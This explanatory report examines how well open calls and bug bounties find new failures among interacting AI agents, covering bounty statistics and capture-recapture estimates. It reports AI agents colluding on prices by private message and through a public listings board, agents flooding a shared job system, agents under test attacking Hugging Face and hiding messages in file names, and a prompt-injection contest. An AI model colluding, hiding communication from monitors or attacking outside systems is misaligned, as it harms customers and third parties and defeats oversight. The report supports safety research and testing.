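# How well open calls find new failures among interacting AI agents

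## What counts as a new multi-agent failure, and as finding one

Companies now run AI agents in groups as well as singly, and a group can fail in ways that testing each agent alone does not reveal. An organisation can pay a small team to search for these failures, or invite anyone to report them, usually for money or recognition. Software companies have long used both methods to find security flaws. Open invitations are much newer for groups of AI agents, and it is still uncertain how well they work for this purpose.

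Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing experiment that illustrates this kind of failure. Several AI agents with identical wholesale costs sold into the same market, each trying to maximise its own profit. Once they had a private channel for messages, they agreed on price floors by the third round. Nothing broke down in the ordinary sense, since each agent competently pursued the goal it had, but in a real market customers would have paid higher prices.

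### Why a group can fail when its members pass

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as an AI system that observes an environment and acts in it, often to reach a set goal. Most agents discussed today combine a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with software that gives it tools, a memory and a way to exchange messages. Developers mostly test agents one at a time. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that system cards, the safety documents developers publish with new models, contain almost no tests of how agents interact. The exceptions are some basic tests for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and a simulated business contest called Vending Bench Arena.

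Agents that pass tests alone may still fail as a group. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give a small demonstration with simulated traffic in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Either rule clears the road if everybody follows it. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The low failure rate without that training ties the failure to the mix of conventions and rules out a general inability to drive.

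Agents can also cause harm by behaving too similarly. Anthropic gave a group of agents a shared system with limited capacity for running jobs and no other means of coordinating. The agents set up programs that queried the system 30 times a second to get their own jobs through, and in one run 2.4 million requests led to 117 accepted jobs. One agent doing this would be a nuisance at most. Engineers know this general pattern from older technology, where interactions among controllers can cause accidents even when every component works as designed. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous systems, uses this point to argue that checks on components cannot replace checks on the whole system.

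Separate ownership makes matters worse because an agent may serve its owner perfectly and still work against another agent whose owner wants something different. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) add in *Guardrails Between Agents* that the usual safeguards (training, prompts, monitors) belong to whoever operates an agent, so outsiders who deal with that agent can't rely on them.

A multi-agent failure is a harm that arises from how AI agents interact and that testing each agent alone may not reveal. Hammond and colleagues similarly exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single system. For example, a web page with hidden instructions that trick one agent into leaking a password exploits an ordinary security flaw. It becomes a multi-agent failure if the instructions make the agent pass them on to the next agent, and so on through a network.

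### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues wrote for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this area. They sort multi-agent failures by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and by how closely the agents' goals match. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite a shared goal, as with the drivers who all wanted to let the emergency vehicle through.

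Conflict means that parties fail to cooperate because their goals differ. The term covers any outcome, in a setting where goals partly overlap, that the parties could have made better for at least one of them without making it worse for another. Overfishing is therefore a conflict even if nobody fights. In GovSim, a set of simulations by Piatti and colleagues, language models share a lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. Even the best models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

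Collusion is unwanted cooperation. The pricing agents are one example, and German petrol stations are another, from the real economy. Many of these stations adopted pricing algorithms from 2017 on, and Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with any competition. Hammond and colleagues read this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted to collude, but they concede that collusion has no universal definition. The classic cases involve secrecy, intent and usually a broken law, and two algorithms that drift towards high prices may involve none of these. Anyone judging reports of collusion has to decide beforehand which of these features to require.

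Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors behind the three failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (a group acquiring goals or abilities that no member has) and multi-agent security.

Engineers who build teams of agents tend to use a different list. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which covers 1,642 recorded runs of seven software frameworks. It has 14 failure modes under three headings: system design, misalignment between agents, and the checking of results. A typical entry is an agent that accepts a teammate's output without verifying it. In MAST, a team fails when it misses the objective of its task, so the pricing agents did not fail by that standard, because they did what their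 task required. MAST suits an owner who wants to know why a team of agents did not deliver, but most of the harm from collusion falls on people outside the team.

Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) observe in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* that studies of this kind also assume all the agents work for one owner. They recorded more than 2,500 runs in which each agent acted for a different person or organisation and held documents and instructions that the others could not see. They derived 20 failure modes from these runs, including collusion, leaked secrets, and reports that a document did not exist when another agent had it.

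### Open calls, dedicated teams and calls for proposals

An open call invites anyone to submit findings, usually for money or recognition. Examples include prize challenges, public red-teaming contests (in which people compete to make an AI system misbehave), and bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay for valid reports of security flaws in named products. A dedicated team, which security people call a red team, is a small in-house or contracted group that an organisation pays for its time to look for failures. A team costs the same whether or not it finds anything, whereas a typical bounty pays only for valid reports, so unsuccessful entrants are not paid for their work.

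"Open call" can also mean an invitation to apply for research funding. In June 2026, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a call worth up to $10 million from Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and other funders. Researchers could apply until 8 August for grants of up to $300,000, or of between $300,000 and $1 million, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*. The programme funds future research and does not offer rewards for submitted failures. It may well lead to discoveries, though, because the topics in Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* include red-teaming methods that could reveal new collective failures.

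Palisade Research's *Misalignment Bounty*, by contrast, was a call for findings. It asked the public for reproducible cases of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals, received 295 submissions and gave awards to nine. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) falls between the two types. In it, the British research agency sought a partner to build an arena for testing the security of interacting agents. ARIA addressed the request to contractors, but the arena is to be open to anyone in the world, with a prize pool of several million pounds.

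### What a report has to establish

Reid and colleagues distinguish a failure mode, the mechanism by which a system can fail, from a risk, which also includes how likely the failure is and how much damage it would do. A submission to an open call normally establishes only the mechanism. One transcript of agents fixing prices shows that they can do so under the conditions of that run, but it is little evidence of how often they would.

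The conditions under which a failure occurs are therefore part of the finding. In the markets that Shekkizhar and colleagues simulated, some models colluded in almost every run when their prompts encouraged it, others consistently refused, and none colluded without such encouragement. In Anthropic's experiments, sellers colluded when given only a profit motive. These results do not contradict each other, because the experiments used different models and markets. But if a report omitted the agents' instructions, a judge could not tell which of the two situations it described.

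A finder also can't rely on whether the task came out right. Shekkizhar and colleagues had two agents negotiate compensation for a breach of a service contract. Both agents filed the same $24,000 settlement, which passed all ten checks on the outcome. But during the negotiation, the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the incident, and anyone who looked only at the settlement would have missed this.

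### Instance, variant and class

Findings differ in how new they are. An instance is another case of a known failure. A variant is a known failure in a new form or setting, and a class is a kind of failure that nobody has described before.

If other agents agreed by private message on the price of hotel rooms, the market would differ from that of the pricing agents, but a monitor that reads the messages would catch both cartels, so it makes sense to count the second as another instance. When Anthropic took private messages away from the pricing agents, they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. This is a variant, because the harm is the same but the monitor has no messages to read, so stopping the cartel takes another defence.

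A new class would require a different kind of harm. Hammond and colleagues recount how, in 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until they were offering a biology textbook for $24 million. No cartel would choose that price, since nobody would pay it. It came from a feedback loop, which would have been a new class of failure to someone who knew only about price-fixing. Feedback loops are now on the list too, so to get credit for a new class, an entrant would have to find a failure that involves neither price-fixing nor a feedback loop.

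Whether a failure is new depends on the list we compare it with, and on how coarse that list is. Anderson discusses a 2026 incident in which agents being tested at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and used file names inside a compromised software repository as a hidden message board. He holds that researchers had anticipated such events, since Hammond and colleagues had already warned that groups of agents could collude and gain dangerous capabilities. The incident therefore added no new class of failure, but the message board made of file names may be a new variant, and one that is useful to know about for anyone who has to monitor agents. On a still coarser list, almost nothing would be new. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) note in *Beyond the Leaderboard* that theorists identified coordination among autonomous agents as a hard problem decades before language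 models, and that only the mechanisms are new, such as roles that developers describe in loose everyday language.

Fine-grained lists of failures also lead to disputes about what is new. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares three failures in teams of forecasting agents with the entries in MAST. Two fit well. In one, a team suppressed a correct minority view, and in the other, a chain of agents turned thin evidence into a confident forecast. In the third, the agents drifted to a midpoint between their estimates, which matches no entry cleanly. One judge could call it a variant of the nearest entry and another could call it a new class, which would affect the payout in a contest with prizes for novelty.

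Shekkizhar and colleagues made the most careful attempt at grading. They compared each of their 20 failure modes with MAST and marked it as shared, sharper, reframed or native to the setting with several owners. "Shared" corresponds roughly to an instance and "native" to a class, with variants in between. Cemri and colleagues had stopped extending MAST when further runs showed no new modes, though they did not claim that it was complete. Shekkizhar and colleagues then found new modes in a setting with several owners instead of one, so a search that stops finding new failures may have exhausted only the setting it covered.

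The question of how well open calls find new failures therefore has a separate answer at each level. Different levels also matter to different people. A shop that is about to let an agent set its prices needs an instance, because it wants to know whether this agent will collude in this market. Someone who designs next year's safety tests can produce instances at will but has too few classes of failure to test for.

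### Yield, coverage and the share that is new

Yield is the number of new valid findings per dollar spent, per report read or per hour of checking. The choice of measure can change whether a call seems worthwhile. Palisade's bounty made one award for about every 33 submissions, which looks poor if reading time is the main limit but may look fine if prize money is.

Coverage is the share of existing failures, or kinds of failure, that a search has reached. It is harder to measure than yield because nobody knows how many exist. The two measures can also give different results, as in an experiment on software flaws. Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum search 15 open-source projects, and compared them with independent agents that each searched an assigned piece of the code. Both groups used the same model, Claude Mythos Preview. The coordinated group found 266 flaws while processing 27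 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write), a yield of about ten per million tokens. The independent agents found 21 while processing 6.5 million, or about three per million. But Anthropic had limited the independent agents to the core code, and roughly half of the 266 flaws were outside it. Within the core, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

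Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets. The group found more than twelve times as many flaws as the independent agents but missed nine of their 21, so its coverage was far from complete. Both sides were AI agents from one laboratory, so the experiment is not evidence about open calls. It does show why low yield alone is no reason to drop a method, since that method may find flaws that the better one misses. In bug bounties, duplicates (valid reports of something already reported) offer a similar clue to coverage.

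The remaining measure is what share of valid findings are only new instances, what share are new variants and what share open a new class. For example, an open call might bring in 200 valid reports, all of them only new instances, while a dedicated team with the same budget produces ten, one of which describes a new class. The call would have twenty times the yield, but new classes would make up none of its findings and a tenth of the team's. These numbers are invented, and nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison for multi-agent failures. Software security has a longer record of open calls, so much of what can be said about using them on agents has to start there.

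## How many people take part, and how unevenly they find things

The usual argument for inviting everyone is that different people find different faults. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) gave this idea a mathematical basis in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*. They started from the puzzle of why large programs improve so slowly under testing. Records of IBM's mainframe operating systems showed that the chance of a failure on the t-th test fell only as k/t, where k is a constant. A single bug should disappear faster than this, because if it affects a share E of all possible inputs, its chance of surviving t random tests is e^(−Et), which soon approaches zero.

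Brady and colleagues proved that many fast declines can add up to this slow decline when some bugs in a program affect far more inputs than others. Testing removes the bugs that affect many inputs first, and the remaining ones are harder and harder to find. The number of bugs found then grows with the logarithm of the number of tests, so going from 1,000 tests to 10,000 finds about as many new bugs as going from 10,000 to 100,000.

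Real testers, however, don't choose their tests at random. They concentrate on the uses they expect and the areas they know, so bugs elsewhere survive no matter how long they keep testing. In the experience of Brady and colleagues, a debugging team makes rapid progress and then stalls, but somebody else who takes over the "tested" program often finds important bugs quickly. Each tester in effect puts the program into a different environment. Brady and colleagues concluded that testers should work in parallel instead of one after another, because each would then find bugs more often.

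Nobody seems to have tested this theory on groups of AI agents, but it might apply to them. In a simulated market, for example, an economist might change the number of sellers while a network engineer might delay the sellers' messages, and each could trigger failures that the other would miss.

### Results from 35 bug bounties

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, tested the theory on 35 public programmes at HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other organisations. The number of bugs found grew as the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so twice as many researchers would find about 2.1 times as many bugs.

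This fits the theory, but the support is weaker than it looks. The comparison is between programmes, and a company with a large, faulty product and generous rewards would both attract more researchers and have more bugs for them to find. The data also cover only rewards paid, so they leave out anyone who searched and found nothing. If every researcher counted found at least one bug, the numbers of researchers and bugs were bound to rise together to some extent.

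Within a programme, the share of researchers with more than x finds follows a power law, falling roughly as 1/x^1.63. Raising x tenfold therefore makes such researchers about 43 times as rare. If the power law held for any number of finds, the top 10% of researchers would find about 41% of the bugs and the top 1% about 17%. In reality it has an upper cut-off, which Maillart and colleagues put at about 40 bounties in their text but about 400 in a caption. A cut-off at 400 would lower the top 1%'s share to about 15%, and one at 40 would lower it to just under 10%.

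Researchers also have a reason to leave a programme after a few finds. Maillart and colleagues estimated a researcher's expected payoff by multiplying the chance of reaching a k-th bug in one programme, which falls as k^−1.85, by the total reward up to that point, which grows as k^1.40. The expected payoff therefore falls as k^−0.45, so at the tenth bug it is a little over a third of what it was at the first. Across all programmes together, it rises slowly, as k^0.19. Researchers can therefore expect to earn more by moving between programmes, and they seem to do so. In the simplest of four statistical models, each newly launched programme was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports a month to each existing one.

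New programmes benefit from this movement and tend to begin with a rush. On the curve fitted by Maillart and colleagues, weekly discoveries fall as time to the power −0.4, so week 10 brings about 40% as many as week 1, and week 100 about 16%. This means only about a third of the first year's discoveries come in the first ten weeks, although they write that the initial peak accounts for most discoveries. An organiser who closed a call after ten weeks would miss the other two thirds. Walshe and Simpson, in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, also found that reports kept coming. In four of the six programmes they plotted, the rate of discovery stayed fairly constant after an initial surge.

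This persistence may come partly from the software, since companies keep adding code and with it new bugs. A fixed simulation of trading agents would not gain new bugs this way, so participants might run out of failures to find sooner. Maillart and colleagues advise organisers to publicise major updates, which can set off another rush, and the organiser of a simulation could likewise publicise new markets or models.

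### How concentrated the finds are

Other counts of paid bounties come fairly close to the power law. Hata, Guo and Babar, in *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs*, traced 2,504 people through 82 programmes. About 60% of them had received a single bounty, while the top 20% had received 64% of all bounties, compared with 54% under the power law. Ellis, Huang and colleagues studied 61 HackerOne programmes and Facebook's for a book chapter, *Fixing a Hole*. According to Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins*, the 7% of people with ten or more bugs received 1,622 of the 4,145 bounties in these data, or 39%, compared with 36% under the power law. The top 1%, 13 people, received about 10%, as one would expect from a tail that stops at 40. The agreement is only rough because the power law describes single programmes and both data sets combine several.

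The skew can be more extreme where one technique works on many targets. Walshe and Simpson found that 100 people had sent 40,690 of the almost 72,000 reports on HackerOne as a whole, and that five of them had sent almost a tenth of the total. They also cite a study of HackerOne and the Chinese platform Wooyun by Zhao, Grossklags and Liu (2015), in which over half of the participants had sent one report and the top 100 had sent an average of 147.

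*A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (Ruohonen and Allodi, 2018) examines a platform that pays nothing and accepts two simple types of website flaw. One of its 703 participants had reported more than 23,000 of the 158,794 flaws, too many for anyone to find by hand. That count mostly reflects the reach of an automated scanner, so it is poor evidence that this person notices things others would miss. A log-normal curve fitted the data slightly better than a power law, so the exact shape of the distribution's tail remains uncertain.

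In *Productivity and patterns of activity in bug bounty programs*, Luna, Allodi and Cremonini (2019) compared HackerOne with a closed programme for selected Google employees. They warn that general comparisons between programmes can mislead because both the people and the software vary so much, and they recommend comparing similar subsets of participants.

Most of these figures leave out the people who find nothing, who can be the large majority of participants. HackerOne advertised more than 300,000 sign-ups, but Trail of Bits points out that this number includes abandoned accounts and people who never find a bug. In 2015, nearly 600 participants sent HackerOne about 1,500 reports on its own software. The reports identified 58 valid flaws and earned rewards for 41 people, about 7% of the participants.

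### Whether to hire the best finders instead

Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, uses the figures in *Fixing a Hole* to argue that, because so few people do so much of the work, an organisation should hire the most productive finders as consultants. The organisation would control the terms and avoid a flood of trivial reports. The finders would not be giving up large incomes, since the top seven people in Facebook's programme earned an average of $34,255 a year from it, and the top six on HackerOne earned $16,544. Trail of Bits sells this kind of consulting, so it has an interest in the conclusion, though the figures come from independent researchers whom Facebook funded. *Fixing a Hole* itself recommends keeping bounties but redesigning them for the best people, with closed invitations, prices that rise with each valid report, and grants that pay even when a search finds nothing.

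Maillart and colleagues argue that security researchers complement one another and that one can't simply replace another. People cannot easily change their skills and habits of thought, so once they have found the bugs they are suited to finding, further ones get much harder to find. Their example is Uber, which designed its 2016 bounty partly to select experts from the crowd and hire them. Organisers can't rely on such experts to keep finding what the crowd would have found, and researchers who don't expect a job offer may lose interest. Maillart and colleagues therefore advise organisers to spend their effort on recruiting new people instead of on keeping those who have already done well.

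The skew alone cannot settle this dispute. A bounty usually goes to the first person who reports a bug, so if the best finders had stayed away, others might have found some of the same bugs a little later. Their share of the rewards is therefore an upper limit on what a programme would lose without them. The top 1% on HackerOne also reported bugs to nearly five programmes each, on average. Moving between targets helped make them productive, and a company that assigned one of them to a single product would lose that benefit.

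The best finders also do not form a fixed group. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) studied 957 bugs that 487 researchers reported to Google in 2023 and 2024. After Google raised its rewards in July 2024, the number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, but a small group of them were far more productive than earlier newcomers. Google would have missed these people if it had hired its best finders in June and closed the programme.

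It is less clear that larger crowds help by themselves. Ruohonen and Allodi think adding people would do little to increase the number of flaws found, but nearly all the flaws on the platform they studied were of one type, which leaves little room for different skills. In *An exploratory study of white hat behaviors*, Zhao, Grossklags and Chen (2014) analysed 16,446 reports from 3,254 people to Wooyun, which accepted a wider range of flaws. According to Dark Reading's *Diverse White Hat Community Leads To Diverse Vuln Disclosures*, severe bugs came to outnumber minor ones as the number of active users grew, and competition led people to search more widely. Much else may have changed on the platform as it grew, so this is suggestive at best. On balance, though, the evidence supports hiring a few strong finders in addition to an open call more than it supports hiring them instead of one.

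### Skew in contests on AI

Recent AI contests show some of the same unevenness. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people hid instructions in emails, files and web pages to make AI agents act against their users. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Four of the five attack templates that worked most widely each came from a single person, and one of these four succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios. But the organisers grouped attacks by similar wording, so anyone who kept reusing their own text would tend to end up in a group with no one else. Other participants may have had the same ideas and worded them differently.

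Successes in this contest rose roughly in line with attempts until the end, with little sign of front-loading. This may be because the organisers removed only exact copies of an attack, so participants could keep scoring by making small changes to a template that worked. A bounty, by contrast, normally pays for a flaw only once.

*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses a ten-day contest with 11 set tasks. Of 504 people who registered, 217 solved at least one task, and the typical active player solved ten. Nobody could score more than 11, which ruled out a long tail and makes the results look far more even than those of a bug bounty. Differences in skill appeared in the last task, which required players to chain several steps to get past access controls. Of the 123 people who solved the other ten tasks, 72 also solved this one, and only two people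 solved it without solving all the others. Failures among interacting agents also tend to unfold over several steps, so the smaller number who solved the last task is probably a better guide to how many people could find them.

An even smaller share of entrants may submit solutions when a task requires specialist work. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a European Space Agency contest to find hidden triggers in AI forecasting models. Of the 1,396 people who joined, 230 submitted a solution. Several teams reused code that one participant had published. Such sharing helps weaker entrants but makes their searches more alike, and according to Brady and colleagues' theory, a crowd's benefit comes from the differences among its members.

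### When few people have the skills

To find a new failure of cooperation or a new form of collusion, a person may need both to understand incentives and to build and run a group of agents. The engineering alone reduces the number of people who succeed. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) describes an agent-building contest in which 25 teams scored above zero and 11 reached the final ranking. Some submissions failed because of packaging or format errors before the agent could be evaluated, and each of these failures used one of the team's 50 attempts.

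Nobody appears to have counted the people who know both game theory and agent engineering. If a call attracted 500 entrants, one in ten had each skill, and the two skills were unrelated, about five people would have both. If finders of multi-agent failures are as unequal as finders of software bugs, the outcome would depend heavily on who those five were. Five people drawn at random have about a 5% chance of including someone from the top 1% of finders, compared with over 99% for 500 people. Two such calls could therefore end very differently by luck alone, and finding nothing in one of them would be weak evidence that there was nothing to find.

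An employer who hired people for this work would still need some way to recognise the best ones. Software bounties have produced years of public rankings, but no comparable record exists for multi-agent failures, and an open call may be one of the few ways to create one. An organiser can also reduce the need for one person to have both skills, for example by letting entrants form mixed teams or by supplying a working simulation whose rules a game theorist can change without writing an agent. In the invented example, this would open the search to all 50 entrants who know game theory, and the chance of including someone from the top 1% would rise from 5% to about 40%.

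## What duplicate reports say about what is still undiscovered

People who search the same product separately will sometimes report the same fault. These duplicates help show how much remains to be found, although somebody has to read each one and its sender usually earns nothing. The larger the share of reports that repeat earlier ones, the closer the participants probably are to having found everything they can. The organiser of an open call for multi-agent failures would have few other clues about when to stop.

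### How often people find the same flaw

Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, studied security reports on two web browsers, Mozilla's Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. Of the 25,358 valid Chromium reports between 2008 and 2022, 3,905 (15.4%) were duplicates. Of the 6,066 valid Firefox reports between 2012 and 2022, 1,262 (20.8%) were duplicates. Employees sent about half of the Chromium reports and 70% of the Firefox ones, so these figures do not reflect bounty programs alone.

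The share of flaws that more than one person found is lower than the share of reports that are duplicates, because some flaws attract several reports. In stable releases, the versions that ordinary users run, people rediscovered 8.63% of Chromium's flaws and 9.27% of Firefox's. If one flaw out of ten draws six reports and the other nine draw one each, five of the 15 reports are duplicates, but people have rediscovered only one of the ten flaws. The share of flaws is the better guide to how much of the product people have searched, while the share of reports helps in planning how many people must read them.

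Both shares also depend on how many people are searching and how long each flaw stays open, since nobody can rediscover a flaw after developers have fixed it. Atefi and colleagues give these figures for stable releases and for development releases, which mainly testers use:

| Release | Outside reporters | Flaws rediscovered | Average days to a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, stable | 1,297 | 8.63% | 81 |
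| Chromium, development | 198 | 4.26% | 12 |
| Firefox, stable | 413 | 9.27% | 74 |
| Firefox, development | 285 | 12.37% | 103 |

Atefi and colleagues conclude that flaws are easier to find in Chromium's development releases than in its stable ones, even though the development releases had half the rediscovery rate. Those releases also had less than a sixth as many outside reporters, and developers fixed their flaws almost seven times as fast. Slower fixes leave more time for people to report the same flaw again, so a simulated market that nobody repairs during a contest should produce more duplicates than a browser with equally many searchers and flaws.

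A flaw is most likely to be rediscovered in the first few days after it is first reported. The chance then drops quickly and levels off, so that a flaw that has stayed hidden for months is about as likely to turn up in one week as in the next. Atefi and colleagues infer that a limited number of flaws are quick and easy to find, while others may stay hidden for a long time. If calls on AI agents follow this pattern, a burst of duplicates in the first week would show that people had found the easy failures, but we would learn little from it about the rest.

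Bug bounties can have far more duplicates than the browsers did. According to SecurityWeek's *Invitation-Only Bug Bounty Programs Becoming More Popular*, the bounty company Bugcrowd analysed 37,000 reports sent to 166 programmes between early 2013 and mid-2015. In public programmes, about 40% were duplicates and 35% were invalid. Excluding invalid reports, as Atefi and colleagues did, raises the duplicate share to about 62%. In invitation-only programmes, 26% of reports were invalid, but SecurityWeek gives no duplicate share. It reports a "signal-to-noise ratio" of 18% for public programmes and 36% for invitation-only ones. If 36% is the share of useful reports, up to 38% could still have been duplicates, so invitations may have reduced invalid reports much more than duplicates. These figures are more than a decade old and predate the use of language models to search for bugs.

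Language models may since have made duplicates more common. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bagnall, 2026) estimates that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, free software for sharing files and printers over a network, are now reported more than once. This is one developer's impression, but it is a share of flaws and is over three times the rate for stable browser releases. A month earlier, Lang (2026), an engineer at Red Hat, described independent groups using language models to find the same flaw before developers had released a fix. Lang used this to support the view that a model will give similar results to anyone who asks it a similar question. If so, duplicates may be rising only because more people are using the same tools, and the rise would not show that few flaws remain.

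### Estimating a total from two searches

Biologists have a method for turning overlap into an estimate of a total, which Geer (2015) applies to software flaws after explaining it with frogs in a pond. Someone catches n1 frogs, marks them and lets them go. Later they catch n2 frogs and find that m of them carry a mark. If the marked frogs have mixed evenly with the others, the marked share of the second catch should be close to the marked share of the whole pond. With N frogs in the pond, m/n2 is then about n1/N, and so N is about n1 × n2/m. The version in common use adds a few ones, which reduces the error in small samples and avoids dividing by zero when no marked frog turns up:

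N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

For software, two separate searches replace the two catches, and the flaws found by both correspond to the marked frogs in the second catch. This use of capture-recapture is well established. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, trace it to a 1992 study that treated the defects each inspector found in a software design as one catch.

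In Anthropic's experiment on software flaws, the coordinated group found 266 flaws (n1), the independent agents found 21 (n2), and 12 flaws were found by both (m). The formula gives (267 × 22)/13 − 1, or about 451 flaws in total. The two searches together found 275 different flaws, so about 176 would remain undiscovered.

The estimate of 451 is naive because the independent agents searched only the core code. The coordinated group found 12 of the 21 flaws those agents found, or 57%, which is evidence of how thoroughly the group searched the core. The estimate in effect applies the same rate to the rest of the code, where nobody has checked whether it holds.

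A fairer calculation uses only the core, where the coordinated group made about half of its finds, or 133. The formula gives an estimated total of (134 × 22)/13 − 1, or about 226. The two searches together had found about 142 of these, which leaves about 84 undiscovered. The method gives no estimate for the code outside the core, because no second search covered it.

Even the estimate of 226 is imprecise, because it depends on only 12 matches. It would have been 267 with 10 matches and 196 with 14. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 154 to 298, which accounts only for chance variation.

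### Why the estimate usually comes out too low

The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice some flaws are far easier to find than others, which is how Brady and colleagues explain why testing slows down. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws, each with an 80% chance of being found in any one search, and 100 hard flaws, each with a 10% chance. Two independent searches would each find about 90 flaws, and about 65 of these would be found by both, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of about 125 flaws. The two searches together would have found about 115, so the organiser would think that only about ten remained, when the true number is about 85.

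The browser data contain such differences. In Chromium, people were more likely to rediscover flaws involving permissions than other types of flaw. They also rediscovered critical flaws more often than less severe ones, and Atefi and colleagues suggest that this is partly because critical flaws earn higher rewards. If so, paying more for one kind of failure also makes the overlap between reports less informative about the other kinds.

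Shared habits have a similar effect, because searchers who think alike find and miss the same things. This is a particular risk with AI agents. In another Anthropic experiment, 30 agents built on the same model began work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. Both searches in the vulnerability experiment also used a single model, so that experiment's core estimate of 226 is more likely to be too low than too high.

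*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) shows how badly an estimate can be distorted when both sources miss the same things. Theodoro used capture-recapture to estimate how many of AI agents' actions were missing from logs, and checked the results against a complete record. Most of the 277 runs analysed involved more than 316 actions. When Theodoro compared two logs that lost entries in the same outages, the 95% interval contained the true number in only ten runs, and the estimate was on average 54 actions too low. Theodoro then compared the actions found in either log with a different kind of record, the changes the agents had left in the system. This time the interval, which was of a somewhat wider type, contained the true number in 269 runs. An organiser who wants to estimate what a contest has missed should therefore choose a second group of searchers whose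 tools and training differ from those of the first.

But the second group can also be too different. If economists report only cartels and engineers report only feedback loops, their findings won't overlap, and the formula will give a huge total even if each group has found everything in its own area. Takamatsu and colleagues compared two ways of finding citations in mathematics textbooks, by label and by name. Only 21.4% of the citations found by label were also found by name, mainly because a textbook author normally uses one or the other, and this inflated the estimate. Comparing an open call with a dedicated team might also overestimate the total, since Atefi and colleagues found that outsiders and employees tended to report different types of flaw.

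False reports also push the estimate up. An invalid report that a judge accepts adds to one list without adding to the overlap. Ecologists have the same problem with genetic sampling, where a laboratory error can create a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again. If a quarter of the accepted reports on one list were invalid, the estimate would be a third too high.

Unequal difficulty and shared habits are probably the larger problems in most searches, so a capture-recapture estimate is usually closer to a minimum. This may not hold if the two groups have very different specialities or the judges accept many invalid reports.

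### The chance that the next report is new

It may also be a mistake to estimate a total at all. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, finds no reason to doubt that the supply of undiscovered flaws is practically unlimited. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) goes further and offers a proof that it is infinite, concluding that researchers should ask how common different flaws are instead of how many remain. Software also changes, and *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) points out that an estimate for a fixed body of code may have little value if developers add new flaws faster than they fix old ones. This problem is greater for groups of agents, since every new model, tool or instruction can create new combinations.

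Duplicate reports can be used to estimate how likely the next report is to describe a new kind of failure. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the method while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to software testing by treating each kind of program behaviour as a species. Suppose that a contest has n valid reports, and f1 kinds of failure appear in exactly one report each. If any one of the n reports had arrived last, it would have been new only if no other report described the same kind of failure. This is true of f1 of the n reports, so the estimated chance that the next report will be new is f1/n.

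For example, imagine a contest with 200 valid reports covering 40 kinds of failure, where 12 of those kinds appear only once. The chance that the next report describes a new kind is about 12/200, or 6%, so the organiser should expect to read around 17 more reports to find one. A related formula gives a minimum for the total number of kinds by adding f1²/(2 × f2) to the number already found, where f1 is the number of kinds that appear exactly once and f2 is the number that appear exactly twice. If six kinds appear twice, this adds 144/12, or 12, which makes at least 52 kinds.

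Böhme tried these formulas on a program that tests other software by feeding it huge numbers of altered files. After testing an image library for 12 hours, the program had found 4,944 paths through the code, 447 of them only once and 70 exactly twice. The second formula gave an estimated total of about 6,370. After a week, the program had found 5,392 paths, and the estimate had fallen to 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was almost a fifth higher than the one-week estimate, even though in theory the formula gives a minimum.

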